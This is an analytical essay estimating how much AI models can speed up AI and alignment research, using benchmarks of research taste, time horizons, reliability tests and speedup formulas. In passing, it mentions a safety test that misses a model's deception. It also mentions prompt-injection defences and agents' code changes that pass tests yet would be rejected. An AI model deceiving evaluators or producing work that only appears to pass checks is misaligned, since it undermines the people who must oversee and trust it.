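Taste is fairly easy to separate from coding. Jaffe and Sherburn had the model they were testing describe experiments, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. When Claude Opus 4.8 did both jobs, it performed about as well as when it only designed the experiments, so dividing the work doesn't seem to hide much of a model's taste.

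Knowledge of a field isn't enough either. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in four areas published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. They reached about 26 percent of the human level at matching the literature that researchers cited, and 18 percent at matching their ideas. This is a strict standard, since a good idea that nobody published counts as a miss.

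General intelligence is harder to separate from taste. Kwa treats early research taste as continuous with ordinary planning. Jaffe and Sherburn found that skill at designing experiments correlated closely with a general index of model ability, but they tested only tactical taste. A model could be good at planning experiments and still be poor at identifying which problems matter.

### Why taste multiplies experiments

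Jaffe and Sherburn, like Lifland, treat taste as a multiplier on experiments, so someone who reaches the same result with half the computing power has twice the taste. A team whose machines are always busy can therefore gain from better taste even when faster coding wouldn't help. Choosing the right problem can matter even more, because a bad choice wastes the project's labor as well as its experiments.

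People develop taste mostly by doing research and seeing what works, so one can think of it as a stock that grows with experience. Taste is largely specific to a field, so even an excellent chemist would need time to develop good taste in alignment. It also loses value as a field changes. A researcher who learned what works on 2023 models may have misleading intuitions about 2026 models.

AI researchers might build up experience faster than people, because copies could share what they learn from far more experiments than one person could run. But written papers convey only part of what researchers learn by doing the work, and a model's intuitions go out of date unless it keeps learning from new results. Experience is particularly hard to gain in alignment, because researchers often can't tell whether an idea worked.

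### The TASTE benchmark

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is the most direct test of research taste in alignment. It showed models pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which one an experienced researcher had preferred.

They started with 93 projects that human researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship program, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have motivated those projects. One question was why defenses against malicious instructions hidden in text do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question. After several rounds of selection, mostly by AI, three proposals remained for each of 45 questions, or 135 in total.

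Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals individually, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for individual scoring and another four for discussion.

Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which reduced the set to 92 pairs.

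Researchers who were not part of the original discussion agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, Baig and colleagues found 83 percent agreement.

### Scores close to guessing

Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60 percent. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41 percent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general agent tasks, but scored only 51 and 48 percent.

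With 92 pairs, chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The 19 scores average 52 percent and also have a standard deviation of about 5 points. If every model had guessed independently, the best of the 19 would score about 60 percent on average. The main results are therefore what one would expect if none of the models had any taste, although they don't rule out a modest amount.

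Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. When it compared proposals, its score rose from 48 percent at the lowest reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers) to 60 percent at the highest. When it rated proposals one at a time, its score rose from 46 to 58 percent. No other model improved with effort in both versions of the test.

The ranking of the models is much less reliable. In the main test, Baig and colleagues asked models to predict a particular researcher's preference. When they asked for each model's own opinion instead, Fable 5 stayed at 60 percent, but Opus 5 rose from 51 to 62 percent and Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, rose from 56 to 62.

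Some errors came from the order in which a model saw the two proposals. Reversing the order changed the probability the model gave to each one, by an average of 25 percentage points for the worst model. Averaging over both orders removes the direct effect on the score, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to do worse.

Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question it was written for. The instructions said not to focus on this, because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. When both proposals were written for the same question, 42 percent of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well the proposals fit that question, compared with 5 percent when the questions differed. Fable 5 judged 69 percent of different-question pairs correctly but only 31 percent of same-question pairs. Hiding the question raised five leading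 models' accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

Another problem was that models preferred proposals they rated as important. These ratings correlated strongly with the models' own preferences, at between 0.56 and 0.83 for five leading models, but only weakly with the researchers' preferences. The researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as novel, but the models gave novelty little weight when choosing.

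### What agreement with experts measures

The 77 percent applies only to pairs that one researcher found easy to decide. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other 53 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. Discussion alone did not raise this, and overall agreement afterward was 49 percent. Agreement reached 68 percent only among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion.

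Baig and colleagues used a model to classify the reasons for 129 disagreements between researchers over proposals. About 23 percent came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work on new cases, and 21 percent came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In another 17 percent, one of the researchers had misread the proposal.

Agreement isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose two researchers each pick the truly better proposal with probability p and make their mistakes independently. Then

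> chance that they agree = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77 percent would mean that each researcher is right about 87 percent of the time, and agreement of 53 percent would mean about 62 percent. If the labels are 87 percent accurate, a model that matches them 60 percent of the time would be right about 64 percent of the time. Correcting for errors in the labels therefore raises the figures for both humans and models, and widens the gap between them.

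However, the researchers' mistakes may not be independent. All ten came from two organizations, MATS and Constellation, and may share ideas about what good safety research looks like. One researcher supplied about 40 percent of the labels. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement overstates how accurate they are, and a model with better judgment than theirs would get a low score.

A trial from December 2025 also suggests that human judgments vary a lot. Baig and colleagues had a model write 40 proposals, picked the two they liked best and entered them in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship without saying who had written them. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

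Models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague. The models had no such discussion, so the comparison isn't quite even. Models might do better if they could search the literature or debate one another.

The biggest limitation is that nobody carried out the 135 projects, so even a perfect score on TASTE would show only that a model can predict what researchers like. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) recounts an earlier study in which experts rated model-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

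### Tests with results to check against

Models do better when there is a result to check their judgment against. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than TASTE did, on how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best model, Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82 percent of the time, with an R² (the share of variation shared by its predictions and the results) of 0.49. Its R² varied widely by task, at 0.94 for programs that detect toxic comments and 0.39 for programs that identify dog breeds.

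The correlation between predicted and actual results is 0.70, the square root of 0.49. By the earlier formula for choosing among many attempts, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranked first would give about 70 percent of the improvement that the best idea would. But in half the cases, Bansal and colleagues had asked for changes that would make the score worse. This probably makes it easier to predict whether a change helps or hurts than if every idea were meant to help.

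Even limited judgment can be useful when experiments take a lot of time or compute. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent a model that predicted which of its ideas were worth running. This raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711. The score rose to 0.729 when the predicting model could run small pilot experiments first, so small tests can make up for some lack of taste.

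TasteVal has the strongest results. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight research problems with a clear score, such as selecting training data for a language model, and recruited 24 experts to work on them. The best expert on each problem was the baseline. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as that expert to reach the same result, a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

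The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so any estimate of this kind of taste soon goes out of date. The quality of their final results is doubling only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either.

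Opus 5 was close to guessing on TASTE, but on four of the TasteVal problems it had a multiplier of 1.12, about level with the best expert. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on those four problems, its multiplier fell to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had known how the scoring worked. Still, we would expect such a drop if models' taste depends partly on having a clear score to aim for.

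Anthropic tested smaller decisions in *When AI builds itself*. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with what the researcher had done. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion as better 51 percent of the time and the suggestion from Mythos Preview, a newer model, as better 64 percent of the time.

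Anthropic had selected these moments for the researcher's mistakes, which favored the models. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. If rates of 64 and 20 percent held in general, a model would choose better than researchers overall only if the researchers made mistakes in more than two-thirds of their decisions.

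Kanke's test is closer to choosing a research direction. Six models, all newer than those in TASTE, each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, working once alone and once as a team. Other models carried out the experiments and rated them. The proposing model's top choice was rated the most valuable of its five experiments 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had listed first worked about as well.

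Many of the proposals were sound but predictable. About 44 percent matched follow-ups that models had listed after reading only the paper, and 5 percent opened a new direction. Kanke had no human researchers do the same task, and models did all the rating, so the results don't measure how far these models are from human taste.

*TastyBench* is an older and less informative test. Mahajan and coauthors asked models to compare descriptions of 38 papers and predict which would gather citations fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all from 2025, did poorly. A paper can gather citations quickly because its method is easy to reuse, which has little to do with whether the paper makes AI safer.

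### From a 60 percent score to lost labor

To convert a taste score into a labor discount, one has to know how much a wrong choice costs. Suppose a team can do only one of two projects and picks the better one with probability p. Then

> share of the better project's value = p + (1 − p) × (value of the worse project ÷ value of the better one)

The table compares a team that picks the better project 60 percent of the time with one that picks it 77 percent of the time. In the last column, AI researchers choose with 60 percent accuracy and human experts with 77 percent, but they otherwise work equally well. The better project is always worth 100.

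| Value of the worse project | Expected value at 60 percent | Expected value at 77 percent | Experts that 1,000 AI researchers equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 96 | 98 | 980 |
| 50 | 80 | 89 | 900 |
| 10 | 64 | 79 | 810 |
| 0 | 60 | 77 | 780 |
| −100 | 20 | 54 | 370 |

If the projects are almost equally good, weak taste barely reduces the AI workforce's value. If one of them is worthless, the workforce loses about a fifth of its value compared with the experts. In the last row, a project does harm, which can happen in alignment. For example, a safety test that misses deception could lead a company to release a dangerous model. In that case, 1,000 AI researchers are worth only 370 experts.

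TASTE can't show which row is realistic, because a two-point gap on a researcher's scale doesn't measure how much more one project would achieve than the other. Accuracy probably also improves when proposals differ more. Researchers agreed more often about proposals that were further apart in score, and if models behave similarly, they would avoid some of the worst mistakes.

Weak taste costs more when there are many proposals to choose from. If ratings and true values both follow bell curves, a judge who picks the better of two random proposals with probability p has ratings that correlate with true value at

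> r = sin(180° × (p − 0.5))

An accuracy of 60 percent gives a correlation of 0.31, and 77 percent gives 0.75. The best of 100 proposals is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the weaker judge's choice would be about 0.8 above average and the stronger judge's about 1.9. The stronger judge could do as well choosing from four proposals as the weaker one does choosing from 100. These correlations are too high for real proposals because the pairs in TASTE were unusually easy to decide. They also measure agreement with researchers rather than the proposals' true value.

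A company with plenty of AI labor could do both projects. If they are worth 100 and 10, two teams would produce 110, or 55 each. That is less per team than the 64 expected from a team that picks the better project 60 percent of the time, so doing both makes sense only if the second team has no more valuable work to do. Doing both also takes twice as many experiments, and someone still has to recognize which project succeeded.

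The discount for poor research taste depends on who chooses the problems. Chen and colleagues gave their agents alignment failures and tests that humans had chosen, so a poor score on TASTE is no reason to count those agents as fewer researchers. If the agents also decided which failures to work on, the discount would apply to all the labor that followed from that decision.

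## Why uneven skills do not match any human level

Claude Opus 5 was about as good as the best human expert at designing experiments when it knew how they would be scored, but it was close to guessing when it had to predict which safety proposals researchers preferred. Human skills tend to come together. Someone who can finish a week-long programming project can almost certainly also read a chart and follow an unusual instruction, so we can infer a lot about what a person can do from a job title like "junior engineer". An AI has a jagged profile, far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. Even if it matches a particular person at one task, that is little evidence of how well it would do the rest of their job.

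### Uneven, unreliable or limited to familiar problems

People use the word "jagged" for three different problems. An AI has uneven skills if it does well at one kind of task and badly at another. It is unreliable if it gets the same task right on one attempt and wrong on the next. It has narrow competence if it can solve problems like those in its training data but fails when an important detail is new.

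Suppose an automated researcher misreads a graph of test results. If it is bad at reading graphs in general, the team can give that job to someone else. If it misreads one graph in ten, a second reading may catch the mistake. If it misreads only unfamiliar kinds of graph, the problem is harder, because the team may not notice that a graph is unfamiliar until the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

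In November 2026, OpenAI published figures showing that its agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The same human engineer could be responsible for both kinds of work.

### Greenblatt's weak junior engineer

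Greenblatt expected an AI to triple research labor while seeming no smarter than a weak junior engineer. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, written at the end of 2024, he also guessed how much this AI, and one as smart as a median engineer, would speed up overall progress, and what length of task each could do:

| The AI generally feels as smart as | Research labor | Overall AI progress | Tasks it can do, in human time |
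|---|---|---|---|
| A weak junior engineer (bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires) | 3 times | 1.6 times | 4 hours |
| The median engineer at a top AI company | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2 days |

He put three question marks after each task length. He also assumed that the company has had some time, such as six months, to learn to use the AI.

Even with its speed, persistence and knowledge, the first AI would still look "really dumb in certain ways" and sometimes make stupid mistakes. But it would work closely with humans on some tasks and ask for their help on longer ones. The company would therefore benefit from its strengths, while employees made up for many of its weaknesses. Judging this AI by how smart it seems would greatly understate its contribution.

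There is now some evidence to compare with the top row. From METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone accounted for a speedup of about 1.7 times. Greenblatt had got his 1.6 by assuming that two-fifths of progress comes from software and that limited computing power removes a quarter of the gain from extra labor:

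> overall progress = 3/5 + 2/5 × (1 + 0.75 × (labor acceleration − 1))

For overall progress of 1.7, this formula gives a labor acceleration of 3.3. Anthropic's models in October 2026 were therefore only slightly past the first level when measured by contribution.

The models don't seem like weak junior engineers, though. A commenter on Greenblatt's post thought that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, already felt as smart as a 60th-percentile junior hire at Google. If so, o3 should have more than tripled research labor, but about a year later Greenblatt put the acceleration at Anthropic at only 1.55. Models seem to have become smart, in this sense, well before they contributed as much as he expected. Speed and knowledge make an AI more useful than its apparent intelligence suggests, while gaps in its skills make it less useful, and he probably underestimated the effect of the gaps.

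This comparison is rough. How smart a model feels is subjective, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The baselines also differ. Greenblatt compared staff with people who had only the AI of January 2023. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's staff already had better models. AI's full contribution is therefore probably somewhat greater than 1.7.

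### Time horizons of 27 hours and 12 minutes

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who tried the same tasks.

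A horizon applies only to the kind of task METR used, even though it looks like a human level. The human times also come from people new to a project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours, and that an experienced team member might finish much sooner. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In earlier tests, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because the models saw poorly.

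Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that is harder to score. The models were improving at it but still much weaker than at coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of alignment research. An AI with a 27-hour time horizon on software tasks might therefore be no help in designing the evaluation that the software is for.

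Long horizons have also become harder to measure, because models now solve most of METR's older tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modeling mistake lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent and affected those for older models less. That error is small compared with the difference between METR's tasks and everyday work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave 26.7 hours, while the companies' own data gave about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam concludes that real research work is far messier than benchmarks and that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do.

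The 12-minute horizon may understate what OpenAI's agents can do. They also completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that take a human two to four hours. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, a model that succeeded at 80 percent of 12-minute tasks would succeed at only about 4 percent of three-hour ones. So the agents' failures can't be due mainly to the length of the tasks. They probably fail at some kinds of task even when those are short, and do well at others even when those are long. Naam discusses another objection, that some tasks may be impossible for anyone. If a fifth of short tasks were impossible, even a perfect researcher could complete no more than 80 percent of them. A single horizon, whether 27 hours or 12 minutes, is therefore a poor description of what the agents can do.

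### Why an average of skills misleads

Averaging uneven skills works only if more of one skill makes up for less of another, and in research it often doesn't.

Suppose research takes only coding and judgment, and a median researcher scores 1 on both. An AI scores 9 on coding and 0.25 on judgment, while a good human researcher scores 2 on both. By the same square-root rule, the value of each one's work is √(coding × judgment).

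| | Coding | Judgment | Average score | Value, working alone | Value, with a lead whose judgment is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9 | 0.25 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Human | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |

The AI's average score is more than twice the human's, but the AI produces less when both work alone. If an experienced lead makes the decisions for them, the AI produces more than twice as much as the human.

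The AI is therefore worth 0.75 of this human in one job and 2.1 in the other, although its skills haven't changed. It matches a human who scores 1.5 on both skills when it works alone, and one who codes nine times as well as the median researcher when it works with the lead. Anyone who claims that the AI "equals" some researcher has to specify what help it gets. The lead's time is also limited, so directing the AI leaves less of it for other projects.

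Under the square-root rule, extra coding can make up for some weakness in judgment. If a project's value depended only on the weaker skill, the AI working alone would produce 0.25, an eighth of the human's 2. With the lead, the AI would produce 4 and the human would still produce 2.

### The same simple question, many times

A test of very simple questions shows how unreliability differs from uneven skill. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four, made up of an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a group, a model had to answer all four questions correctly on four tries each. Those five models passed 86 percent of the groups on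 average, and the highest score was 92 percent, for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model with an independent 97 percent chance of being right on each try would get all 16 right only about 61 percent of the time. The models did much better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on one try and at least once in four tries 97.9 percent of the time, so trying again hardly helped. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall in the stricter score came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, which is better described as uneven skill than as unreliability.

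The gaps can be very specific, however. A model that failed one question usually did fine on its close variants. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant, but there were very few errors on the other three. Such a gap would be hard to predict from a model's performance on similar tasks.

The models' pattern of results also differs from a weaker human's. The types of question in the test that people found hard tended to be easy for models, and vice versa (rank correlation of −0.64). People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had more trouble with counting objects and reading text in pictures.

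These results don't show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had failed and at least three of four people had solved. People still answered only 91 percent of the original questions correctly. Someone with that chance on each of four variants would get all four right 68 percent of the time if the errors were independent, but nobody tested the people repeatedly. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from visual mistakes, which probably matter less in research that is mostly code and text. On the groups without images, the nine best models met the strict standard 83 to 97 percent of the time.

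### Twenty steps at 95 percent

By the same multiplication as in Kremer's O-ring model, an AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has a

> 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent

chance of getting 20 dependent steps right. How much checking helps depends on whether the checker finds the errors and whether the AI can correct them. The table assumes that the checker never rejects correct work and that the AI gets one more try at any step where the checker finds an error.

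| Errors the checker finds | Result of trying again | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | No second try | 36 percent |
| All | Right 95 percent of the time | 95 percent |
| Half | Right 95 percent of the time | 59 percent |
| All | Half the errors recur however often the AI tries | 59 percent |

The last row resembles the finding by Kelly and colleagues that about half of the models' shortfall came from questions they never got right. Unlimited retries would raise the chance of success to only 60 percent. A different model or a human might do better than the same model trying again.

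Finding half the errors may be realistic when the only check is an automated test. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have refused to merge about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests.

The timing of the check also affects how much labor a project takes. If the team can find and fix each error immediately, retries add about 5 percent to the work, so 1,000 AI researchers finish as many sound projects as 950 who never make mistakes. If the team can tell only at the end that something went wrong, and has to start again, an average project takes 2.8 attempts and the 1,000 are worth about 360 such researchers. Neither figure includes the labor of checking. If nobody can find the errors at all, about two-thirds of the finished projects are wrong.

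People, like AI models, fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore argues that METR should compare models with people's actual success rate at each task length. On that basis, it estimates that AI would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR puts little weight on its figures for human reliability because the people it tested had poor incentives to finish long tasks, so the comparison may make AI look better than it is. Still, it would be unfair to expect an AI to complete a month-long project without a mistake when few people could.

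### Crowded topics and empty ones

Checking helps least when the AI and the checker both rely on what usually works. In 8 percent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle even though the question had changed the key condition. An AI researcher could make a similar mistake by using a standard test for deception on a model where it no longer works.

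Economics provides some evidence about whole research projects. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) had a language model compare pairs of economics papers, some by AI agents and some by humans, and pick the better one. The results gave each paper an Elo rating, as in chess. To measure how familiar each paper's topic was, Zampa compared its abstract with about 1.7 million others and calculated how similar the closest 100 were.

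AI-written papers did better on crowded topics. Each additional standard deviation of similarity to existing work was associated with 45 more Elo points for AI-written papers (95 percent interval 7 to 83) and 11 more for human-written papers (−34 to 56). This fits the idea that AI agents depend more than people do on having earlier work to imitate.

The evidence is weak, though. There were only 41 human papers, all from leading journals. The difference between the two slopes could easily be due to chance when measured in Elo points, although it was statistically significant on the tournament's other rating. Also, the judge was a language model and may have rated papers higher because their topics were familiar, although one would then expect it to rate familiar human papers higher too.

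The effect was also modest. On the usual Elo scale, a 45-point advantage means winning 56 percent of comparisons with an otherwise equal paper. The human papers averaged 480 points more than the AI papers, so choosing more familiar topics would have closed very little of the gap.

Alignment researchers often have less earlier work to draw on, especially when they study behavior that appears only in new models. Zampa estimates that an AI paper two standard deviations further from existing work would win 37 percent of comparisons with an otherwise equal AI paper, instead of 50 percent. This drop could be much larger in alignment, where a new question may also require a new method, whereas even an unusual economics paper can use standard statistical methods on public data.

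## How tasks left to humans limit the total speedup

When AI does some parts of research much better than others, people keep doing the parts it does badly, and those parts take as long as before. Suppose an alignment project takes a team ten weeks, nine for coding and one for working out what the results mean. If an AI does all the coding instantly, the project takes one week. That is ten times as fast, and making the AI a better coder won't speed the project up any further.

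### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument in 1967 about machines that split a calculation among many processors. The rule that bears his name is

> total speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

where a is the share of the original working time that goes to tasks AI speeds up, and s is how many times as fast those tasks become. People still need 1 − a of the original time for their own tasks, and the AI needs a ÷ s for the rest.

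| Share of work sped up (a) | Total speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | Total speedup if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI does half the work 10 times as fast, the total speedup is already close to its limit, but if AI does 99 percent of the work 10 times as fast, the total speedup is still less than a tenth of its limit.

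As Anthropic's staff merged more code (added it to the company's shared codebase), human code review became a bottleneck. People also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Automating some of the review can shrink the first bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

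Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks in fixed proportions. Under that assumption, the ten-week project needs nine weeks' worth of coding for every week of interpretation, however fast coding becomes. A real team that could code almost instantly would probably work differently. For example, it might write many more checks so that the results took less time to interpret.

The team in the earlier example spends half its time coding. When coding becomes five times as fast, Amdahl's law gives a total speedup of 1.7. This is the same as the team's uplift on old tasks, because the law measures how much faster people could finish the work they used to do. The value of the team's work rose more, by a factor of 2.2, because the extra code was also worth something.

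### When one kind of work can make up for another

How much a team gains from the extra code depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If the time needed to produce a unit of code falls by 1 percent relative to other work, a team that divides its time well will increase its ratio of code to other work by about σ percent. At σ = 0, more of one is useless without more of the other. At high values of σ, either can easily replace the other.

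The general formula, which economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES), is

> total speedup = (a × s^(σ−1) + (1 − a))^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes s^a, which is the square-root rule for a team that spends half its time coding. For the example team, the speedup is 1.7 at σ = 0, 1.9 at σ = 0.5, 2.2 at σ = 1 and 3 at σ = 2.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same idea to AI research as a whole. Standard growth models measure all research in one unit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do:

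> research output = (average of r^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here r is the amount of work that goes into each task, whether humans or AIs do it. At σ = 0.5 both exponents are −1, and the formula is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. As σ approaches 0, only the smallest value counts.

This formula gives the amount of research a company could do with unlimited AI labor if AI can do a share α of the tasks and L human researchers do the rest.

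1. The humans spread themselves evenly over the remaining tasks, so each of these tasks gets L ÷ (1 − α) of human work.
2. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As r grows without limit on the automated tasks, r^((σ−1)/σ) therefore falls to zero, and those tasks add nothing to the average.
3. What remains of the average is (1 − α) × (L ÷ (1 − α))^((σ−1)/σ).
4. Raising this to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

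> ceiling on research output = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli calls this the human-bottleneck bound. The table shows it as a multiple of what the humans could do alone:

| Tasks automated (α) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

At 90 percent automation, the maximum speedup is 10 times if σ = 0, as in Amdahl's law, and 100 times if σ = 0.5. In both cases, people who used to cover all the tasks now work on only a tenth of them, so each remaining task gets ten times as much human work. At σ = 0.5, the unlimited work on automated tasks also makes up for some of the shortage of human work, which multiplies the total by another ten. At σ = 1 or above, the speedup has no maximum.

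A company needs a lot of AI labor to get near these ceilings. For example, with 100 human researchers, 90 percent automation and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is the work of 10,000 researchers. If each AI is as good as a human at the tasks it can do, adding 1,000 AI researchers raises the total to about 1,100, so each AI adds about as much as one human researcher. With 10,000 AIs the total is 5,500, and with 100,000 it is 9,300. The last 90,000 each add only about 4 percent of a human researcher on average.

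Nobody has measured σ well for research. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation, and notes that similar models use 0.5 to 0.67. These values come partly from estimates of how easily machines replace workers across the whole economy, which may have little to do with research. Tadepalli's full range is 0 to 0.83, which at 90 percent automation puts the ceiling on the speedup between 10 and about 760,000 times. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could keep the speedup well below any of these ceilings.

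### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's records provide some indirect evidence about σ. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024, when that figure was flat. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from a few percent before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

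Kwa calculated what the factor of 8 would imply if each new line of code were as useful as an old one. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. At σ = 1, the uplift (serial labor acceleration) is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This result would be fragile if it depended on σ, but it hardly does. Kwa shows that

> increase in code = (coding speedup)^σ ÷ (uplift)^(σ−1)

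where the coding speedup is how much more code a person produces per hour of coding. For each value of σ, he calculated the speedup that would explain eight times as much code:

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5 percent | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17 percent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50 percent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 percent | 2.91 |
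| 3 | 4.2 | 95 percent | 3.07 |

The uplift is close to 2.8 whether code is a good or poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, people won't want much more code, so they would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would also leave them far more time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they would spend most of their time coding, so a modest speedup is enough to explain the extra code.

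The match is close partly by luck. Near σ = 1, σ stops affecting the uplift when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 8. If Anthropic's output reached 30 times the old level, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 8.5 at σ = 2. Code output rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then 8, so this method may soon stop giving a clear answer.

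The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. If that share were a third instead of half, the uplift would be 2, and if it were two-thirds, the uplift would be 4. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, and he is substantially uncertain about it.

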